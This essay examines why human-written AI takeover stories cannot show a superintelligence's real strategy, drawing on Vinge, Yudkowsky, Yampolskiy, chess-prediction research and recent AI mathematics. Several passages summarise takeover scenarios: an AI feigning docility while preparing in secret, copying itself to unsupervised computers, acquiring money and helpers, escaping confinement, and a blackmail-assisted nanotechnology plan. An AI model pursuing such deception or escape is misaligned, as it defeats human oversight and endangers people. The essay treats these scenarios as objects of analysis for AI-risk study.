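# Why human authors cannot write a superintelligence's actual strategy

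## Where the argument comes from

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including planning. Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) warn that such a machine could take control of the world if its goals conflicted with human ones. Listeners usually want to know how. Several writers have replied with a takeover story, a detailed scenario in which an AI gains control of the world against human wishes. Many of them caution that a human's story can contain only plans that a human can think of, and that a real superintelligence would do something different and probably better.

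The authorship argument began as a science-fiction editor's remark to a young writer and later became a claim about AI.

### Why readers ask for a story

Without a story, the danger seems vague. A reader told only that a superintelligence "would find a way" does not know whether the way involves money, weapons, hacked computers or willing human helpers, and so has nothing to examine. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote one of the best-known takeover stories. In *One Extinction Scenario*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they defend using a story because stories persuade where "dry reason" does not. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, told Daniel Filan in the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that nobody else had written a realistic scenario for the arrival of superintelligence,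 and his team thought somebody should.

Readers can attack every detail of a story. In *A grim stealth takeoff scenario*, michael-dean-k (2025) recalls a plot of Yudkowsky's in which a superintelligence designs mosquito drones that carry a virus and kill everyone at once. The blogger never found this plot believable but still fears superintelligence, and offers a replacement that starts with a self-improving AI in a laboratory that seems to have contained it. A less sympathetic reader could dismiss the whole warning because the drones seem implausible.

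Detail makes a danger vivid, but it also makes a story less likely to come true, even where each detail is reasonable. Suppose a story has twenty turns, and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it. The chance that events follow the whole story is then 0.8 to the twentieth power, or about 1 per cent, so the story is almost certainly wrong as a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares concede the point about their own scenario. Lifland described a similar tension to Filan, saying that the team aimed for the most plausible story it could tell in that much detail.

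The authorship argument is a separate reason to expect error, and it applies regardless of the number of details. Even if a story contains only one move, a human chose that move.

### A rejection letter

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In 1962, as a high school senior, he planned a story about the first man whose mind was linked directly to a computer. Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that his younger sister thought it dull except for the part about an experimental chimpanzee, so he wrote the chimpanzee's story and saved the human hero for later. John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought the story, "Bookworm, Run!", and published it in 1966.

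The chimpanzee, Norman, has a brain wired to a powerful computer, and he absorbs everything in the United States government's files through a connection that somebody forgot to cut. He escapes from the most secure base in the country and works out that a Soviet spy ring is operating nearby, which the military had missed. The army catches him largely by luck, because he strays too far from his computer and his mind falls apart. The general in charge fears what a man would do with the same equipment, since "we can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we". He assumes that a cleverer creature would do at least as well as a chimpanzee did in under six hours. Later writers used the same form of reasoning in takeover stories.

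Vinge never wrote the sequel with the human hero. He did once try "something similar", but Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge quotes only this opening, in an afterword to "Bookworm, Run!", so Campbell's reasons are partly a matter of inference. Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them only as children or in disguise.

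Classics of Science Fiction's *If we can't imagine human superintelligence can we describe it in fiction* (2025) calls Campbell's reasoning "silly" because he had published stories about space travel decades before NASA and about atomic bombs before 1945. The post takes the obstacle to be that nobody knows what being superintelligent feels like. Its reply to that obstacle is fair, since novelists often describe experiences they have never had. A writer can also describe a rocket without knowing how to build one, because readers will accept that it flies. But a brilliant plan has to appear on the page as a series of steps, and a writer who can set down those steps has thought of the plan. The writer could instead call a character brilliant and leave the plan out, but this amounts to following Vinge's advice to keep such characters offstage.

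### From a writer's problem to a claim about the future

In the same afterword, Vinge writes that he tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He thinks writers face this whenever they consider the creation of intelligences greater than their own, because history then reaches "a kind of singularity", where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond human understanding. Humans would be to such an intelligence as a dog is to a bright man such as Mark Twain, who could have predicted television when no dog could.

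Vinge had been using the word "singularity" in this sense since a panel at an AI conference in 1982. He gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The paper starts from the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s had defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Vinge suggests that science-fiction writers were the first to feel the consequences. They tried to write specific stories about what technology might do, and they increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Galactic empires had once seemed to belong to beings beyond human comprehension, but by then even an empire of a few planets did.

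Vinge's paper distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs very fast, while "strong superhumanity" is a mind of higher quality. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at great speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever reach a human insight. He complains that most speculation concerns the weak kind, but he argues that even a weakly superhuman mind could not be safely confined. His example is a person imprisoned at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. Vinge does not say what the advice would be, and the example loses little without it. It is an early prediction that an AI would win that deliberately leaves out how.

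Campbell's remark was about what an author can write. To reach a conclusion about history, Vinge needed two further claims. He argued, mainly from the steady improvement of computer hardware, that people would build superhuman minds, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also assumed that those minds would then drive events, based on an analogy with the rise of humans among the animals. Someone who rejects either claim can still agree with Campbell about fiction.

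In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, Vinge described the world after the singularity as "intrinsically unknowable" to people on this side of it. Taken literally, this is too strong to support a warning, because if nothing about that world could be known, nobody could know that it would be bad. Vinge did not consistently take it literally himself. In his 1993 paper, he predicted that confinement would fail and listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible results.

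### Yudkowsky's two rules

Yudkowsky adopted a narrower version of Vinge's obstacle. His rule about fiction, which he named Vinge's Law, is that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author would have to be that smart to know what such a character would really think. Authors can cheat a little, for instance by spending months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds. The rule appears in a series of Tumblr posts on writing intelligent characters. *Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters* (katydee, 2014) recommended the recently finished series to readers of the forum LessWrong in December 2014.

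The companion rule, which Yudkowsky calls Vinge's principle, applies outside fiction. It holds that a person cannot exactly predict the actions of a smarter agent, but may predict that the agent will reach its goal. The standard illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. It appears in *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking about AI. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. The entry restricts the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play.

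An agent's path is the sequence of moves it makes, and the outcome is the state of the world that results. Vinge's wall kept humans from foreseeing either, but under Yudkowsky's principle they can partly foresee the outcome even though they cannot foresee the path. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* opens with the passage about Campbell's letter and then rejects the view that humans can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves. Without this change to Vinge's view, the authorship argument would be of no use to people who warn about AI, because their case requires confidence about the outcome without knowledge of the path.

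Yudkowsky described the idea behind the rule about prediction six years before the posts on fiction, although the names suggest that it grew out of the rule about characters. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he recalls a friend driving him to the airport through a strange city. He could not guess a single turn but was quite sure they would arrive. By 2016 he was applying the principle, under Vinge's name, to a technical problem. In *Vingean reflection*, he considers an agent that designs another agent and must approve the design without knowing what that agent will do.

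### Three takeover stories

Three stories come up repeatedly in disputes about the argument. The oldest, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), describes a takeover in four phases. Researchers build an AI that can improve itself, and it improves until it far exceeds them. It then prepares in secret, perhaps while pretending to be docile, and acts openly once it is strong enough not to need secrecy. As an example, Bostrom borrows a plan from Yudkowsky in which the AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, then pays, blackmails or fools somebody into mixing the vials they send back, producing a primitive nanotechnology. Bostrom tells readers not to fixate on such details, which are "in any case unknowable", and thinks a superintelligence could probably conceive a better plan than any human can.

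*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues in April 2025, narrates the near future in much finer detail. AI companies automate their own research, the resulting systems lack the goals their makers intended, and competition between the United States and China discourages caution. In one ending the AIs kill almost everyone, and in the other people slow down and keep control. The scenario drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants, according to its credits. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written another scenario in August 2021 that correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. That record is respectable, but it covers years in which people made the decisions, so it is weak evidence for the chapters in which a superintelligence makes them.

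The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a story about an AI called Sable, which an invented company trains and then loses control of. Sable copies itself onto computers that the company does not supervise and acquires money and human helpers. The story ends with human extinction. In the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the story is a prediction. They wrote several options into the plot where they could, to illustrate their view that many routes lead to the same end.

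### The argument in plain words

A superintelligence plans better than any human. A takeover story written by a human contains only plans that a human thought of, and a superintelligence that can find a better plan for its purposes has no reason to use a worse one. The story therefore does not show a superintelligence's actual strategy.

The argument does not establish that a takeover would happen or succeed. Someone who thinks a takeover is impossible can accept every step and add that the superintelligence's actual strategy would fail too.

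It is also unclear whether the argument implies that a takeover story understates a superintelligence's real strategy or misdescribes it. Bostrom observes that a human mind invented the DNA plan, and he treats this as a point in the plan's favour because a superintelligence would have at least the strategic ability needed to devise it. On this lower-bound reading, a takeover story shows the least a superintelligence could do, because it could use the story's plan or a better one. But human authors also choose plots that readers can follow and will believe, and a strategy chosen only for its chance of success need not resemble those plots.

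A claim defended in this way may also be impossible to test. Suppose a critic shows that the mosquito drones would not work, and then that the mail-order DNA would not work either. A defender can answer each time that these were only a human's ideas and that the real plan would be better. If the defender would give the same answer whatever the critic found, the claim is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. The answer is not always an evasion, since a beginner who refutes his own best guess at Deep Blue's next move still has no reason to expect a win. However, the beginner can test the claim that Deep Blue would beat him by playing against it.

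## Why a smarter agent's moves cannot be predicted exactly

The authorship argument has four premises:

1. A human thought of every plan in a human-written story.
2. A superintelligence can find plans that humans do not find.
3. Some of those plans are better than the best human plan.
4. A superintelligence would use the best plan it finds.

If a superintelligence's best plan is better than anything a human has thought of, then no human has thought of it. The story contains only plans that humans have thought of, so it does not contain the strategy a superintelligence would use.

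### Where the weight falls

Premise 1 is close to a tautology, since an author who writes out a plan step by step has thought of it. Adding more authors does not help. *AI 2027* drew on tabletop exercises with hundreds of people, but all of their ideas were human ideas. An author could copy out a plan written by an AI without having thought of it, but that AI would have to plan as well as the superintelligence in the story.

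Premise 2 almost follows from the definition. A superintelligence plans far better than any human, so it would be odd if it never found a plan that humans had missed. In a small enough world, though, there might be no such plan to find. People have long known how to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a superintelligence could not improve on that. Arbital makes an exception for domains that are "extremely simple and sufficiently closed". Few people would describe politics, computer security or biology that way.

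New plans are also easy to produce, since anyone can add a pointless detour to an old one. The important question is whether the new plans are better, so a critic should concentrate on premise 3. Premise 3 implies premise 2, because a plan better than the best human plan is one that humans did not find.

Games provide the clearest evidence that people can miss better plans. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading human players of Go, a board game that people had studied for many centuries. The Future of Life Institute recounts that human professionals expected a strong player to build visible territory early, and thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. But AlphaGo's goal was only to win, and early territory turned out not to be the best way to do that. It is less clear how far this applies to taking control of the world, because Go has fixed rules and AlphaGo could practise by playing complete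 games against itself, whereas a superintelligence could rehearse a takeover only in simulation.

Premise 4 is doubtful where many plans are about equally good, even though it sounds like part of what it means to be a good planner. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to imitate the chess program Stockfish 16. When one of these networks had an overwhelming advantage, it rated several moves as near-certain wins and chose among them somewhat at random. In one game it passed over a checkmate in three moves for one in five. A superintelligence with an overwhelming advantage over humans might choose among takeover plans in the same way. If a plan from a published story were almost certain to work, a better plan could improve on it only slightly, and the superintelligence would have little reason to prefer the better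 one. The authorship argument is therefore strongest if a takeover would be difficult, because only then would the quality of the plan make much difference.

### The chess proof

Writers who defend the argument often appeal to Vinge's principle, and the Deep Blue example amounts to a proof of it. Suppose a player weaker than Deep Blue could tell exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position. That player could make the same moves and so play as well as Deep Blue, which contradicts the assumption that the player is weaker. So nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue can tell where it would move in every position.

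The proof depends on the words "in any position". Someone who had foreseen a single game could replay Deep Blue's side of it, but would not know what to play once the opponent made a different move. The proof therefore rules out a general ability to predict Deep Blue, but not correct predictions of particular moves or games.

An observer who cannot predict Deep Blue's exact move can still assign probabilities to its possible moves. If Deep Blue has twenty legal moves, an observer who gives each a 5 per cent chance has a well-calibrated forecast, as Arbital points out, although not a very useful one. A better observer would give some moves a higher chance than others. When Deep Blue plays a move that the observer thought unlikely, the observer should usually conclude that the move was better than it looked. This applies premise 4 to a single move, because the observer assumes that Deep Blue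 chose the best move it could find.

Vinge's principle does not work in reverse, since failing to predict an agent is no sign that the agent is smarter. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but a reader's comment on Arbital's *Deep Blue* notes that Kasparov had won their 1996 match 4–2. He was the better player then and presumably still could not foresee all of the program's moves. Things with no intelligence can be just as hard to predict. AI Impacts' *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* explains that nobody can aim the ball perfectly, and a slight error in aim changes the direction in which it bounces off a disk. Real events are often unpredictable in this way too, so a takeover story would probably get something wrong even if its AI were no smarter than its author.

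### Yampolskiy's version

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, extends the proof from chess to decisions of every kind. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. His claim is that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions that a smarter-than-human system will take to reach its goals, even if they know what its final goals are. He argues by contradiction:

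1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. The supposition leads to a contradiction, so it is false.

The second step is doubtful, because it assumes that anyone who can predict a decision can also make it. That is hard to dispute in chess, where a player does nothing except choose moves. Elsewhere, people often predict actions that they could not carry out. A concertgoer who has read the programme can predict which sonata the pianist will play next without being able to play it. Someone might correctly predict that a superintelligence will break into a bank's computers without knowing how to do it. But someone who could predict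 every command it would type could type the same commands and rob the bank. So the proof works for predictions detailed enough to act on, and much less well for the looser predictions that make up most of a story.

Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions about superintelligent systems could do better than chance. He suggests as a rule of thumb that the amount of surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence. The paper offers no measurements to support this rule, which would be difficult to test without an agreed scale of intelligence.

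In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list dozens of results about what AI systems, or the people who manage them, cannot do, and record whether each has been proved. They mark the unpredictability of superhuman AI, the subject of Yampolskiy's earlier proof, as proved but not rigorously, with the query "definition of superhuman?" They add that the proof does not rule out occasional predictions that are imperfect but precise enough to be useful, and they ask how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough.

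### What a less clever predictor can do

The simplest way to predict a program is to run it. A child with a copy of Deep Blue could find out its move in any position without understanding chess, which is why Arbital limits the principle to people working "without machine aid". A reader commenting on the entry asks whether somebody could carry out Deep Blue's calculations by hand. The reader admits that this would take impractically long, but in principle it would produce the right moves. In both cases a person makes the same decisions as the program without being as clever, so Yampolskiy's third step fails unless the person has to do the thinking unaided and at a reasonable speed.

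Running a copy of a superintelligence to predict its moves was not an option for the takeover stories written so far, because none of their authors had one to copy. It would not be an easy solution for later authors either, because a copy makes the same decisions only if it receives the same information, and running it would mean running a second superintelligence to find out what the first might do.

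Some moves are predictable without any such help. A chess player in check may have only one legal reply, and a beginner who knows the rules can name it. In other positions, one move is obviously better than the rest. *Measuring Fidelity to a Computer Agent*, by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master who investigates cheating, discusses these positions. When a chess program rates one move well above the others, a strong human player is much more likely to find it, so matching the program on that move is weak evidence of cheating. ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating* describes a case from the 2006 world championship, in which Veselin Topalov's team accused Vladimir Kramnik of getting help from a computer. More than 80 per cent of Kramnik's moves in one game matched the choices of Rybka, the best program of the time. Regan confirmed the figure but rejected the accusation.

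One game may be unusual, but less clever predictors also do well over large numbers of positions. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on about 15 billion Stockfish ratings, covering every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. The networks rate each move from the current position alone, whereas Stockfish searches through possible continuations. In positions from a separate set of games, small networks picked Stockfish's top move about 63 per cent of the time. This is far better than guessing, since an average position has roughly thirty legal moves. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) describes a much simpler kind of predictor that still found Stockfish's top move in 33.5 per cent of cases.

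However, the networks are much weaker than Stockfish. In a tournament among chess programs, the largest network was rated 2299, while the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data was rated 2711. Under the standard rating formula, a player that far behind would be expected to score about 9 per cent of the points. So a much weaker player can predict most of a stronger player's moves, as Vinge's principle permits, and still lose badly because of the moves it gets wrong.

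Someone writing a takeover story would be right less than 63 per cent of the time. The networks learned from billions of examples of Stockfish's judgement in a game with fixed rules. Nobody has any record of how a superintelligence chooses between plans, and it would not be limited to thirty legal moves.

The strength of the proof also depends on whether "smarter" means faster, broader or deeper. If a superintelligence is only faster than humans, a person who spends a year on a decision that it makes in a second may predict that decision without being as smart in this sense. If it is only broader, with expert knowledge of every field, a virologist might predict what it will do in a virus laboratory and a banker what it will do with its money, though neither could predict the whole plan. The proof is most convincing for a deeper mind, one that notices things no human would notice in any amount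 of time. An author is therefore more likely to get the plan right in a story where the AI wins mainly through speed than in one where it wins through insight.

### Guessing a forty-move game

An author might try to write down, before a game begins, all forty moves that a stronger player will make. If each guess has a 60 per cent chance of being right, given that all the earlier ones were, the chance of getting every move right is 0.6 to the power of 40, or about 1 in 750 million.

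Even an author who guesses each move correctly 90 per cent of the time would predict all 40 of a player's moves in a game only about once in 68 tries. An even chance would require about 98.3 per cent accuracy per move, and anyone who could achieve that against all opponents would play almost as well as the player they were predicting.

However, at 60 per cent accuracy, a commentator who watches the game and guesses each move just before it happens will get about 24 of the 40 right. If the guesses are independent, the commentator has about an 87 per cent chance of getting more than half right. Someone who checked only whether the commentator was usually right would therefore be impressed, even though the commentator would almost never predict the whole game.

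The author of a story has a harder task than the commentator, who sees the actual position before each guess. Once the author makes a mistake, the written game differs from the real one, and the remaining guesses may be about positions that never arise. An author who guesses each move correctly 60 per cent of the time gets an average of only one and a half moves right before the first mistake. The author also has to guess the opponent's moves. Even Deep Blue could not have written out its games against Kasparov in advance, because it could not predict his moves. Similarly, a superintelligence with an excellent strategy might not know its own path beforehand, because its later moves would depend on how people responded to earlier ones.

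Real games also mix easy moves with hard ones. Suppose the author always gets twenty of the forty moves right because they are obvious, but gets each of the other twenty right only 20 per cent of the time. The average is still 60 per cent, but the chance of guessing the whole game falls to about one in a hundred trillion. Easy moves raise the author's average but do little to help the author get the whole game right. They also do little to explain why the stronger player wins, since a weaker player would have found them too.

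Even a perfect judge of chess moves cannot always predict which move a program will choose, because some moves are equally good. Regan (2016), in *Four Data Science Curveballs*, reports that chess programs give their top two moves the same value in 8 to 10 per cent of positions. In those positions, the values give a human no reason to expect one move over the other. Over forty moves there would be three or four such ties. A predictor who knew the value of every move could play as well as the program, but would have to toss a coin at each tie and so would predict the whole game correctly only about one time in twelve.

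### Which parts of a story could be right

The odds improve if the author describes the game less precisely. A five-stage account, with stages such as an early attack or an exchange of queens, would be right about 8 per cent of the time if each stage had a 60 per cent chance given the ones before. A physics result cited by Yampolskiy supports the general idea. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some processes are predictable in broad outline even though nobody can work out their details without running through every step. The same might be true of a takeover story, but a broader description is less helpful to people who asked how the takeover would happen. "It gains access to more computers" is a safer guess than a named security flaw in a named company's network, but a security engineer could do less with it.

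Human authors are most likely to be right about the broad steps that almost any successful plan would include. Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligence could have almost any final goals, but that all sufficiently intelligent agents would converge on the same instrumental goals, which are goals that help achieve other goals. If he is right, these steps are the closest a takeover comes to having forced moves, as in chess. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable takes two such steps when it copies itself and acquires money. An AI with quite different aims might do both, so Yudkowsky and Soares could be right about these steps and still be wrong about everything that makes the plan clever. But the comparison with forced moves is loose. The rules of chess determine when a player has only one legal reply, while the claim that a superintelligence would need money has to be argued for, and a sufficiently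 good planner might find a way to do without it.

An author could even be right about the whole plan. The proofs show that humans cannot reliably pick out what a superintelligence will do, but the authorship argument makes the stronger claim that its strategy is not in the story at all. White has twenty legal first moves in chess, so anyone can write a list that includes Deep Blue's first move without knowing which one it is. In the same way, people who write enough takeover stories might include the real strategy in one of them without being able to tell which. This is most likely if the best plan is simple. If the best plan is to be so useful that governments willingly hand over control, many humans have already thought of it, and premise 3 is false of the plan in outline. Neither the chess proof nor Yampolskiy's proof rules this out. But an author who tried to write the superintelligence's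 conversations with each government would again be guessing a long sequence of moves.

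## Three senses in which a plan can be beyond a human author

Premises 2 and 3 of the authorship argument hold that a superintelligence can find plans that humans do not find, and that some of those plans are better than the best human plan. People can miss a plan for different reasons. They may have overlooked it, as a chess player overlooks a good move that is obvious once a friend points it out. The plan may be hard to find, so that people could check it if they were shown it but could not come up with it themselves. Or it may be unrecognisable, so that people could read every step and still see no reason to expect it to work.

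Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, does not distinguish these three senses when he describes an agent that wins with options people "didn't imagine, couldn't invent, and wouldn't understand". But people often fail to imagine things they could have invented, and they understand many things they could never have invented.

### Overlooked plans

Experts overlook options even in their own subjects. One old problem is to find the fewest colours needed to paint an infinite flat surface so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey ruled out four by finding a network of 1,581 points that cannot be coloured this way with only four colours, and Jaan Parts later shrank the network to 509 points.

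In 2026, OpenAI ruled out five colours as well. The proof first shows that if five colours were enough, there would also be a five-colouring of a better-behaved kind, called "weak measurable", and then shows that no colouring of that kind exists. Mathematicians had already studied measurable colourings, the main ingredient of the proof, but using them to settle the question for all colourings was new. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, admits to assuming at first that the proof came from a clever search for a bigger network.

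Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist, failed to consider a kind of result he knew well. Researchers have long looked for faster ways to multiply two matrices, which are tables of numbers. For square matrices, the number of steps grows as a power of the matrix's size, and in October 2026 OpenAI brought that power down to 2.25. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch recalls expecting that either somebody would improve on 2.25, or nobody would for a while and he would begin to suspect that it was the best possible. Within weeks OpenAI proved a lower bound, a limit that no method can beat. Gasarch had "never even thought about" that option.

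The colouring proof was also better than what people had tried, as premise 3 requires, because it ruled out five colours, while the searches for networks had ruled out only four. But overlooking a plan is a weak obstacle, because a second author might think of it, or the first author might a week later.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Adding authors helps much less if the plan is hard to find. The standard example in computer science is a problem called 3-SAT. Given a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", the task is to set each letter to true or false so that every condition is met. With 300 letters, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible answers, but checking one takes only a single pass through the list.

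Good algorithms do not have to try every answer. The exponential-time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with *n* letters must grow at least as fast as 2^(*cn*), for some fixed number *c* above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains how OpenAI disproved the hypothesis by finding an algorithm that beats this bound. Finding an answer is therefore easier than many researchers had supposed, but the new algorithm's guaranteed time still grows far faster than the time needed to check one.

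Mathematical proofs show a similar difference between checking and finding. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies this statement". A checker can test each line without knowing where the proof is going, but somebody looking for the proof has to choose the lines. If there were ten sensible choices at each of 100 lines, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts, while the checker would still read only 100 lines. Mathematicians use insight to avoid most of the bad choices, but sometimes they don't have enough of it.

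A counterexample can be even easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, held that a formula turning one set of numbers into another can be reversed by a formula of the same kind if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same everywhere and not zero. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Fable 5, found a counterexample 216 characters long. Finding it took 87 years, but a reader can confirm it by calculating the determinant and checking that two different inputs give the same output.

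The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is a better comparison for takeover stories, because a group had pooled their ideas on the conjecture. It concerns polyhedra, shapes with flat sides, in any number of dimensions. Moving along the edges of a cube, one edge per step, it takes at most three steps to get from any corner to any other. Hirsch asked whether a shape with *n* sides in *d* dimensions ever needs more than *n* − *d* steps, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos showed in 2010 that some shapes do. Mathematicians then turned to the weaker, polynomial conjecture, that the number of steps never exceeds some fixed polynomial in *n* and *d*, such as *n*² × *d*.

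Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls running a 2010 online project, polymath3, in which mathematicians worked together to prove or disprove this claim, without success. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof, together with a proof of a different conjecture that Kalai had put to another such project in 2015. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, reports that experts had been divided on the answer and that most would not have bet on either side. She also passes on an AI system's estimate that the smallest shape the disproof constructs has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with about ten quintillion digits. People can check the argument, but nobody could find that shape by trying one shape after another, or check it by walking along its edges.

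Huiberts had not read the argument, but believed the result because it came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. Checking a proof this way is different from following it and seeing why it is right. De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that formal proofs can be checked "without recourse to intelligibility". Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen add in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that the proof Lean accepts may not be the same argument as the one written in English. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority".

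Some mathematicians doubt that people will ever absorb most of this work. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) complain of "dense, unreadable proofs" that will use up human readers' limited attention. A more hopeful forecast, passed on by theHigherGeometer (2026), is that people will eventually read the proofs and write better versions, though this will take time. The proof about the exponential-time hypothesis was hard to find, but experts recognised it quickly, and within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted their own simpler proofs. They could hardly have done so if the idea had been beyond them.

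These results are strong evidence for premises 2 and 3 where plans are hard to find, at least in mathematics. The systems that produced them are not superintelligences, and a superintelligence should produce such results more often. People might eventually have found these results themselves, but Kalai's problem had been open for sixteen years. OpenAI says its models averaged about three hours on each of the 722 papers it released in October 2026.

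The implications for plans to take control of the world are less clear, because nothing like Lean exists for them. Even in mathematics, somebody has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a botched version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The botched version lets *a*, *b* and *c* all be zero, which makes it false. A person who tested a takeover plan in a simulation would have the same worry on a far larger scale, since the plan might work only in the simulation.

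Some steps of a plan are still easy to test. A security engineer who received a superintelligence's method for breaking into a bank could try it on a copy of the bank's software. A speech meant to win over a government minister would be harder to test, because nobody can accurately simulate the minister's response. But people can seldom verify human plans in advance either, and a general can see merit in a colleague's plan of attack without proof that it will succeed. A plan is recognisable if people can see why it would probably work.

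### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Mathematicians could follow some proofs that they had failed to find. An experiment in chess tested whether people can also learn to produce such ideas themselves. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its neural network for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

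The researchers treated an idea, or "concept", as a direction in the network's internal activity. Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations and chooses one. They looked for a direction along which the activity was higher at every step of the chosen continuation than in the worse ones AlphaZero had considered, or lower for ideas about what to avoid. They concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to find ideas it had learned late in its training.

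The researchers then kept only the concepts that were both teachable and new. They considered a concept teachable if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero choose the stronger version's moves in positions it had not seen. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They considered a concept new if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, and this test removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

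Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles, usually four for each concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, without names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
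| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the teaching and 47 per cent after it. Their scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop two squares further, to tempt Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour leaves Black's pawn one square forward, which weakens the king's defences. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. A strong player can follow every step. The grandmasters called moves like these "not natural", and one described a solution as a "very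 nice idea which is hard to spot".

The experiment is small, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. No comparison group practised on ordinary positions, so the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, the results suggest that the best human players can miss good plans and then grasp them from a handful of examples, as we would expect with plans that are hard to find.

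The experiment is weak evidence on whether AlphaZero also has ideas that people could never grasp, because the researchers deliberately selected teachable ones. The 97.6 per cent that they discarded were not necessarily beyond human understanding, since many candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. But the selection would also have removed any idea that no student could learn. Even after the teaching, the grandmasters missed more than half of the puzzles, though they had limited time to study.

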